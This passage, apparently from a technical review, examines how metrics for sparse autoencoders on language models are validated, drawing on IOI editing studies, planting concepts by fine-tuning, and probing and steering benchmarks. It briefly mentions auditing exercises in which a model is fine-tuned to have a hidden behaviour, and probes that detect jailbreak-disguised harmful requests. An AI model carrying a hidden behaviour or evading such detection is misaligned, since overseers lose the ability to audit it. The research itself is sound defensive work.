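Averaging works because Makelov and colleagues chose the names and the word order independently. Among the sentences with Mary as the indirect object, every subject and both orders occur about as often as usual, so their vectors average to zero and only Mary's remains. If John were the subject in most of these sentences, Mary's vector would include part of his. They recommend linear regression for such cases.

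The size of these vectors also indicates when the method shouldn't be used. If activations contain no linear trace of an attribute, then as the number of sentences grows, the averages for its values approach the overall average and its vectors shrink to zero. An attribute that a researcher made up would therefore mostly drop out of the dictionary.

To test the result, they compared each edit with the effect of inserting the real activations from a sentence about Mike. For the indirect object and the word order, both led the model to the same prediction in more than 80% of cases at every stage of the circuit they tested. For the subject, the predictions often agreed even without an edit, so agreement is weak evidence. These vectors are better supported than the labels in sparse probing, because altering them changes the model's behaviour as expected.

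They then tried to make the same edits with SAE latents. To avoid assuming that the latents match the three attributes, they let a search pick different latents for each sentence. The search removed or added up to $k$ latents to bring the edited activation as close as possible to the activation from the sentence about Mike. Edits with SAEs trained only on sentences of this type could change the word order and, to a small extent, the indirect object. Edits with SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more changes to have a clear effect.

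As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task sentences with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. These frozen SAEs did much worse on the editing test than ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences, so the test can detect a dictionary that learned nothing. The frozen SAEs did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text, but this comparison isn't quite fair to the web-text SAEs, because the frozen SAEs had encoders trained on the sentences used in the test.

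### Better training reversed the verdict

The first version of the paper concluded that SAEs fell short of the supervised dictionary. Within weeks, the same researchers wrote in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) that this conclusion had been unfair. They had originally chosen SAEs partly by L0 and by how well the reconstructions preserved the model's preference for the right name. For the new paper, they improved the training and selected the SAEs whose edits came closest to the target activations.

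In the better SAEs, swapping one latent for another could nearly match an edit with the supervised dictionary, which also makes only one swap. Gated SAEs did better than standard ones, and TopK SAEs with only three active latents did better still in most cases. Makelov (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) accordingly describe the newer designs as competitive with supervised features in the conference version of the original paper.

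These results show that SAEs of these designs can contain good latents for this task. But the good SAEs were selected using matched pairs of sentences, so it remains unclear whether a researcher could pick them out without those pairs or the supervised dictionary. For a concept that nobody has worked out in advance, a researcher would have to use a proxy metric.

The follow-up tested two such metrics, L0 and the share of the model's preference that the reconstruction preserved. For each of roughly 50 places in the circuit, it compared 56 SAEs, with 14 checkpoints for each of four sparsity penalties. SAEs with a lower L0 tended to produce better edits. Edits also tended to be better when the reconstruction preserved more of the preference, but this relation was weaker and less regular.

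This is one of the few direct comparisons of a standard proxy with known variables in a language model, and it is encouraging for L0. However, the 56 SAEs come from only four training runs per place, and L0 and the edits may both have improved as training went on. Success was also measured by the distance between activations, not by whether the model's prediction changed. If an edit is limited to two latents, an SAE that uses three per activation can replace a larger share of the activation than one that uses 25. Low L0 would then help with the edit even if the latents were no better.

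Edits made with Gated SAEs worked better than edits made with standard ones, but the Gated SAEs' latents had slightly lower average cosine similarity to the supervised vectors. The researchers suggest that the Gated SAEs may have found structure that the supervised dictionary lacks. If so, a measure like GT-MCC that treated the supervised vectors as the true directions would have ranked the two designs in the wrong order. Alternatively, the flexible search may have found useful combinations of poorly aligned latents. Checking whether the same latent works for "Mary" in every sentence would help decide between these explanations.

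### When a small difference in length hides a feature

In the original experiments, Makelov and colleagues also found a case where SAEs missed a variable that the model uses. One attention head's queries (the vectors that determine which tokens it attends to) represent both the subject's name and the indirect object's name, and removing either one changed the model's preference by about the same amount. Across a wide range of widths and sparsity penalties, the SAEs found clear latents for many indirect objects but hardly any subjects.

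The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. To test whether this mattered, the researchers subtracted a fraction of the indirect-object vectors from the real activations and trained new SAEs on the result. The more they subtracted, the more latents for subjects appeared. They saw a similar effect in a synthetic model whose vectors had the same lengths but random directions.

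This experiment changes only a known feature in real activations, so it is better evidence about the cause than a correlation across SAEs. It also identifies a limitation of explained variance. A feature's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its length, but its effect on the model's output need not. Two SAEs could therefore have similar explained variance even if only one contains a variable the model needs.

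The word order caused the opposite problem: it has only two values, but SAEs split it among ten or more latents with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues showed that such splitting can lower the training loss. In a toy dataset with two round clusters of points, an SAE with many suitably random latents achieved a lower loss than one with a single latent per cluster, even with unlimited data. The extra latents help describe where a point lies within its cluster. An SAE can therefore achieve a lower loss while representing a two-valued variable less well, even without the kind of hierarchy that causes absorption.

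### Labels and the network's own variables

For all of these networks, researchers start from a description of the task and assume that the network represents the task in a similar way. This assumption can be wrong even when the description is complete, as it was for Othello. Researchers first found that a nonlinear probe could read the board from the network. Others later did this with a linear probe, because the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black or white.

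Suppose an SAE has a perfect latent for "my disc on e4", but a researcher scores it on "black disc on e4" at every move. The latent matches that label on black's turns but fires for white discs on white's turns. If both colours are equally common on e4, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, and a worse SAE might easily score higher. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by using only the activations just before white's move, which was possible only because someone had already discovered how the network represents the board.

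A description can also pass every test without being unique. With 100 names, the supervised dictionary for GPT-2 has 100 vectors for indirect objects, 100 for subjects and two for word order, and each activation uses three of them. Another dictionary could combine each name with the word order, as in "Mary is the indirect object and comes first". It would need 400 vectors but use only two per activation. It could reproduce any activation that the smaller dictionary can, by adding half of the word-order vector to each name. Makelov and colleagues tried such pairs and found that, after training, the pairs approximated the simpler features. The researchers reasonably prefer the simpler version, but a sparsity penalty would favour the pairs.

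*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies the same kind of test to whole sentences. It defines each concept as a word in a grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject, and trains TopK SAEs as well as SAEs that receive the concept labels during training. Both kinds reconstructed the activations well. The labelled SAEs also had latents that matched the concepts, while the TopK SAEs matched them less well. The paper calls this unsurprising because the TopK SAEs were trained without the labels. The labels alone can't show whether the TopK SAEs scored lower because they missed the model's features or because they divided the sentences differently, perhaps with one latent for "actor" in any position.

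Each step from a label to a feature needs different evidence. A probe that works on new examples but fails on a network with random weights shows that the trained network has learned to represent the information. Only an intervention can show that the network uses it. Removing a direction and training a new probe tests whether that direction alone carries the information. If the new probe still works, the information is also represented elsewhere. There is good evidence that GPT-2 uses the vectors in the supervised dictionary, and the formal-language study shows why this needs to be tested.

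### Planting a concept in a language model

Researchers could also add a chosen feature to a language model by fine-tuning it, or continuing its training, on selected texts. They would then know one thing the model represents, while the rest of its activations stayed natural. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that ranks SAEs by how well they recover a set of planted features and compares that ranking with the proxy metrics, although one may well exist.

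In an auditing exercise, one team fine-tunes a model to have a hidden behaviour and another looks for it with an SAE. Success shows that the SAE helped find that behaviour, but one behaviour isn't enough to rank a panel of SAEs. The auditors might also have found it through a latent for a related concept that the model already had before the fine-tuning.

To test metrics, researchers would first have to show that the model learned the new feature. Suppose they invent 400 surnames and randomly assign half of them to a fictional guild. They fine-tune the model on texts that say who belongs to it, then train a probe for membership on the activations for 300 of the names and test it on the other 100. Before fine-tuning, the probe should be right about half the time, because nothing about the names reveals the assignment. If it does much better afterwards, the model's activations for members now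 have something in common. But the model might answer every question about the guild correctly while the probe still did no better than chance on the other 100 names. In that case, the model would have memorised each name separately, and an SAE would be correct not to have a "guild member" latent.

A concept like this is also a better test case than a secret trigger phrase, because an SAE latent can fire on a particular phrase without representing anything the model learned about it, as the single-word latents in random transformers did.

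The direction should come from a method that doesn't involve an SAE. The averaging method used for GPT-2 would do, provided that members and non-members appear in the same sentences. Its accuracy depends on the number of examples. If activations typically vary around their average by $r$ times the length of the planted vector, and there are $n$ independent examples on each side, the cosine similarity between the estimated and the true direction is about

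$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2r^2/n}}$$

With $r = 5$, the similarity is 0.82 for 100 examples per side and 0.98 for 1,000. With only 100, even a perfect latent would appear to match the planted feature rather poorly. Researchers would then need to add the direction to the activations for a non-member and check that the model treats that person as a member.

A single planted concept, such as one guild, wouldn't be enough. If an SAE recovers half of all features, the share it recovers out of 20 planted ones has a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for 200. The planted features should also differ in frequency. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes a study of a synthetic dictionary in which recovery changed with the range of feature frequencies the researchers specified. Ordinary web text wouldn't mention a planted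 concept, so researchers would have to add it to the SAE's training data. At one mention per million tokens, 500 million tokens of training data would contain 500 mentions. Researchers would also have to train the SAE on activations from the fine-tuned model, since the original model's activations don't contain the feature.

The hardest requirement may be to show that planting didn't make the features unusually easy to find. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts could produce a long vector that is nearly perpendicular to all the others. The experiment with the two names in GPT-2 suggests that even a modest difference in length can determine which features an SAE learns. Researchers could apply the averaging method to natural concepts of similar frequency, such as real professions or towns, and compare the lengths and overlaps of the resulting vectors with those of the planted ones. If the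 planted vectors were twice as long, researchers could mix more ordinary text into the fine-tuning data or stop training earlier.

Makelov and colleagues warn that the objections to toy models also apply when someone injects known features into a real model. This warning is fair for vectors added directly to the activations, because no later layer has learned to use them. Fine-tuning partly addresses this problem, because the model has to learn the feature and act on it. Fine-tuning would also allow researchers to test autointerp and RAVEL, which Chanin had to leave out of the synthetic test.

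Applying a synthetic result to Gemma-2-2B requires four premises. This experiment would mostly remove the premise about how activations arise, since they would come from a real model. Researchers would instead have to assume that SAEs that recover planted features also recover natural ones. They could partly test this assumption by planting some concepts early in a model's original training and others by fine-tuning at the end. If the same SAEs performed best on both sets of concepts, the assumption would be more plausible.

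## Agreement between metrics and success on practical tasks

Psychologists often judge tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to assess a test's construct validity, or how well it measures the unobserved thing. A theory of anxiety implies that anxious people behave in certain ways. If people with high test scores behave that way, this supports both the test and the theory. If they don't, either could be wrong. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added in 1959 that two tests of the same thing should agree, and that their agreement is stronger evidence of validity when they use different methods.

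Valid SAE metrics should rank the same SAEs similarly, and SAEs with high scores should do better at tasks people care about. Researchers can check both on real language models without knowing or planting any features.

### How far the metrics agree

Chanin also compared how the metrics ranked the SAEs in the training experiments, leaving out metrics whose scores varied more between checkpoints than between SAEs. The average rank correlation between metrics was +0.44 for the four very different SAEs and +0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants.

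With four SAEs, a correlation of 0.4 is modest agreement. If one metric ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them C, A, B, D, the correlation is 0.4. Two unrelated metrics would agree at least that well 38% of the time (in 9 of the 24 possible orderings). An average over many pairs of metrics varies less by chance than a single pair, but several of these metrics are the same test at different settings, so the pairs aren't independent.

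The drop to 0.08 looks damning, but correlations shrink when SAEs are more alike, even if every metric measures the same thing. If each score is again the SAE's quality plus independent noise, with variances $s^2$ and $e^2$, the correlation between two metrics is

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

If differences in quality account for 0.44 of a metric's variance across the varied panel, reducing the standard deviation of quality to a third, with the same noise, lowers that share to 0.08. Chanin's most striking example of disagreement on the similar SAEs is a rank correlation of −0.4 between sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten. With only four SAEs, two unrelated metrics would have a rank correlation of −0.4 or lower 38% of the time.

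### Agreement through shared methods

Two metrics can also agree because they make the same mistakes, which is more likely when they use the same data or methods.

| Score | Material | Part of the SAE tested | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Five labelled datasets, including biographies | Encoder | Probes |
| Sae-probes | 113 labelled datasets | Encoder | Probes |
| SCR | Biographies and product reviews | Both | Probes |
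| TPP | Biographies and product reviews | Both | Probes |
| Autointerp | Unlabelled text | Encoder | A language model judge |
| RAVEL | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates | Both | The model's own completions |

If two metrics share an error with variance $m^2$, their correlation becomes

$$r = \frac{s^2 + m^2}{s^2 + m^2 + e^2}$$

A correlation of 0.44 is then possible even when $s$ is zero and neither metric responds to quality. Sparsity could easily be the shared error in Chanin's varied panel, where two SAEs have an L0 of 50 and two have an L0 of 100. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many SAEBench scores correlate strongly with sparsity. Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp can also agree on a broken SAE, as they did when Chanin shuffled the decoder.

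Agreement between sae-probes and RAVEL would be more convincing, since they use different data and scoring methods. Disagreement between similar metrics is a bad sign. SCR and TPP work in similar ways, yet in SAEBench, SAEs with an L0 above 400 had an advantage on TPP but not on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues also class sparse probing and absorption together as tests of concept detection. ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best of all designs at probing with one latent, but every other design beat ReLU SAEs on absorption.

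The metrics could reasonably have low correlations because SAE quality has several parts, which is roughly why Karvonen and colleagues chose diverse metrics. But if the metrics were never supposed to agree, agreement can't validate them, and each one has to be judged by whether it predicts something useful.

### Three negative results

In 2025, three groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classification on the 113 datasets that later became sae-probes. They expected SAEs to help where training an ordinary probe is difficult, so they reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. For eight datasets, they also changed the test texts, for example by translating them.

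One study simulated a practitioner who picks whichever probing method does best on validation data. The practitioner first chose among five standard methods, such as logistic regression, applied to the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and then chose again with probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents added to the list. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result got slightly worse. Adding SAE probes didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when labels were noisy, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

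How well SAE probes appear to perform can depend heavily on the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of datasets when the probes used each latent's maximum over the whole text, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

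*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tests both detection and steering, with 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each has a latent that supposedly represents it. *AxBench* measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. For steering, a language model judge gives the output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

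| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs do badly here, but the comparison between the two SAE rows is more relevant to metrics. Choosing the latent that best detected the concept in 144 labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. The linear probe is among the best detectors but steers worse than either kind of latent. Across the nine methods that Wu and colleagues scored on both tasks, the rank correlation between detection and steering is only 0.33, so a metric that perfectly predicted one could predict the other poorly.

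The third negative result came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They trained probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes hadn't seen. A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. Probes on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and those of other groups.

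### Where SAEs helped

SAEs helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to fire on question marks, and they realised that only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences in a standard dataset, including many labelled as grammatical. They later got similar results by examining an ordinary probe, but found this easier with SAEs because the tools for inspecting latents already existed. They also list others' earlier successes with SAEs, such as removing bias from a classifier and stopping a model from writing regular expressions.

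Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that bad descriptions of the latents had lowered the SAEs' scores on AxBench. So they matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and ignored the automatic descriptions. They scored the matches with a version of the F1 score that heavily penalises false alarms, required each latent to have some effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. On several of the sites, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that scored about 0.6 on AxBench, though prompting still did better.

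Jørgensen and Hansen tested selected latents and simple tags, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts more broadly, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But both experiments used Gemma Scope SAEs, and when Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents under the latents' old descriptions as a check, they got scores close to those in AxBench. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from which latents they used and how they described them. A steering score measures the SAE together with the procedure for choosing latents, and a better procedure can change the score a lot without any change to the SAE.

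### Losing to a baseline and being misranked

Chanin takes the negative results to suggest that the proxy metrics overstate how good SAEs are in practice. That may be true, but the metrics could still rank SAEs correctly. Suppose that five SAEs classify harmful requests with AUROCs of 0.80, 0.83, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.92, while a linear probe reaches 0.999. All five do worse than the probe, but a researcher could still use a proxy metric to pick the best SAE if it ranked them in the same order as their AUROCs.

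To test whether a proxy metric ranks SAEs in the same order as a practical task does, researchers need many SAEs with both a proxy score and a task result. Most of the comparisons above used SAEs from a single collection, but Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained. Although newer designs generally reconstruct better, they were only slightly better for probing, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. With eight designs, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so a useful relationship is still possible.

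When Smith and colleagues reset some of an SAE's latents before training it on chat data, its autointerp score could fall below that of their original chat SAE, even though its results on probing tasks improved. They suggest that the new latents had too little training to be as interpretable as those they replaced, but were more relevant to the task. This explanation is plausible, though it concerns only a few SAEs, and it shows how an average over all latents can miss a change in the few that matter for a task.

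### Usefulness and the recovery of true features

Korznikov and colleagues say that failures on practical tasks cast doubt on whether SAEs recover meaningful features. One could object that an SAE can recover every feature and still be useless for a particular task. In a comment on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025), a blog post about the probing paper, a reader imagined an ideal SAE with no reconstruction error and one clear latent for each of the model's features. The reader argued that this SAE would be extremely valuable for working out how the model computes its answers but might still perform worse than ordinary probes.

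An SAE that recovers a model's true features can do worse on a practical task than one that merges them, if the probe can use only a few latents. Suppose that harmful intent depends equally on 64 independent features, and that a request counts as harmful when their total is above the median. An ideal SAE has a latent for each feature. A probe limited to 16 of these latents captures a quarter of the variation in the total, so its prediction has a correlation of $\sqrt{16/64}$, or 0.5, with the total. It would classify about 67% of requests correctly. A linear probe on the activations can use all 64 features and come close to 100%. A probe on a worse SAE that had fused the 64 features into one "harmful" latent could do the same.

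In the "living room" task of Kantamneni and colleagues, the best latent for detecting the phrase had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French translations of them. The latent had apparently learned the English phrase. If Gemma-2-9B has a separate feature for that phrase, the latent could match that feature exactly and still fail the task.

But the objection doesn't cover all of the negative evidence. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These probes could use every latent, so the limit of 16 or 20 no longer mattered. An ideal SAE would pass this test automatically, because its reconstruction would be identical to the activation. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, the AUROC fell by 0.002 on ordinary test data and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The SAE had therefore lost information that the model represents,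 whatever one thinks of sparse probing. (The latents it did have may still have been accurate.)

The objection also affects what a successful prediction would prove. Suppose that a metric has a correlation of $r_1$ with success on a task, and success has a correlation of $r_2$ with the recovery of true features. The correlation between the metric and recovery can then be as low as

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}$$

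If both correlations are 0.5, this lower limit is −0.5, so a metric that predicts the task reasonably well could still tend to rank SAEs in the wrong order for recovery. If both are 0.8, the limit is 0.28. The limit is positive only when $r_1^2 + r_2^2$ exceeds 1. These are worst cases, but nobody knows $r_2$ for a language model, and the 64-feature example suggests that it can be low. If the goal is only to do the task, only $r_1$ matters.

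### Ninety SAEs scored on interpretability and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, came closest to the kind of study needed. They trained 30 SAEs on each of three language models, covering five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. For each SAE, they computed the autointerp score and the average AxBench steering score of 100 random latents. They measured agreement between the two scores with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

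Over all 90 SAEs, $\tau$ between autointerp score and steering performance was 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means the SAE with the higher autointerp score was better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. However, two thirds of those pairs compare SAEs from different language models, and nobody has to choose between such SAEs. Within the three models, $\tau$ was 0.22, 0.31 and 0.46, so the typical result is about the same.

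Sparsity explains some of this relationship. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with about the same L0, $\tau$ fell to 0.17 on average, with an interval that includes zero. $\tau$ was 0.54 for SAEs with an L0 of about 50 and mostly declined as L0 rose, reaching −0.22 at 520. Autointerp may therefore predict steering performance reasonably well among very sparse SAEs but not among dense ones. Each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs, so the pattern needs confirmation.

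Even the modest overall agreement may be inflated, because language models judged both scores. If the judge writes a wrong description of a latent, it will predict poorly when the latent fires, which lowers the autointerp score. Steering with that latent will also seem to fail, because the output won't contain the described concept. Jørgensen and Hansen showed that such errors greatly affect steering scores.

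Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by about half compared with an earlier selection method, and the relationship with autointerp disappeared. They conclude that interpretability is irrelevant for the latents that steer best. But the analysis they outline compares autointerp with the gain from selection, and an SAE whose random latents already steer well may gain less. Interpretable SAEs could therefore still steer better after selection, even if autointerp doesn't correlate with the gain.

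### A study that could validate a metric

A convincing study would fix one metric and its settings, such as the number of latents, in advance and use it to rank a varied set of SAEs. It would then compare that ranking with results on tasks that weren't used to develop the metric. Fixing the metric in advance matters because, with so many to choose from, one could easily pass by chance. If 34 useless, independent metrics each had a 5% chance of passing, there would be an 83% chance that at least one passed.

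The number of SAEs needed depends on how strong a relationship one hopes to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of $r$ at the usual 5% significance level, one needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

| True correlation with task success | SAEs needed | Pairs in which the better SAE has the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 60% |
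| 0.5 | 30 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 75% |

Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 SAEs, the number that Wang and colleagues had for each language model. With only four SAEs, as in each of Chanin's panels, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.99. Even with 30 SAEs, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.73, which is enough to show that the metric has some value but not how much. The SAEs should also come from separate training runs.

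L0 needs particular care because it can affect both the metric and performance on the task. One solution is to train 12 SAEs at each of three levels of L0, calculate the correlation between the metric and task performance within each level, and combine the three results. The combined correlation could not come from differences between the three levels. These 36 SAEs would provide about as much statistical power as 30 in a single group.

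The best task is probably one where SAEs have already been useful, such as finding flaws in datasets. Kantamneni and Engels suggest that SAEs might beat other methods on a benchmark that requires a lot of interpretability work in a short time. Researchers could take 50 clean datasets and put a known flaw in each, for example by making most of the positive examples end with a full stop. Analysts who don't know the flaws would get a fixed amount of time with each SAE's latents, and the SAE's score would be the share of flaws they found. The researchers would know the flaws, so they wouldn't need a judge to rate the analysts' findings. Each SAE would need a different analyst for a given dataset, because an analyst who had already found the flaw would know what to look for.

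The task must also allow SAEs to perform differently, and its results must be reasonably precise. With 50 datasets and half of the flaws found, the share found using one SAE has a standard error of about seven percentage points. If the SAEs' true shares have a standard deviation of nine points, this noise would reduce a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.39, and the study would need about 50 SAEs instead of 30. Noise is also a concern for steering, because Jørgensen and Hansen found that the AxBench judge gave several outputs a zero for the target concept even though they matched it.

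Researchers may not need to train a new panel. They could start with the results that Kantamneni and colleagues collected on some of the SAEs released with SAEBench. They could correlate every SAE's average over the 113 datasets with its RAVEL score, instead of comparing only the best result for each design. RAVEL suits this better than sparse probing, which uses the same method as the task.

Testing a metric against one task wouldn't be enough, because the same property of an SAE can help with one task and hurt with another. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 were better for probing. In the study of GPT-2's name-completion task, SAEs with a lower L0 allowed better edits, while Jørgensen and Hansen found that L0 made little difference to steering. If a metric predicted success at finding flaws in datasets but not at steering, researchers could still use it to choose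 SAEs for dataset work.
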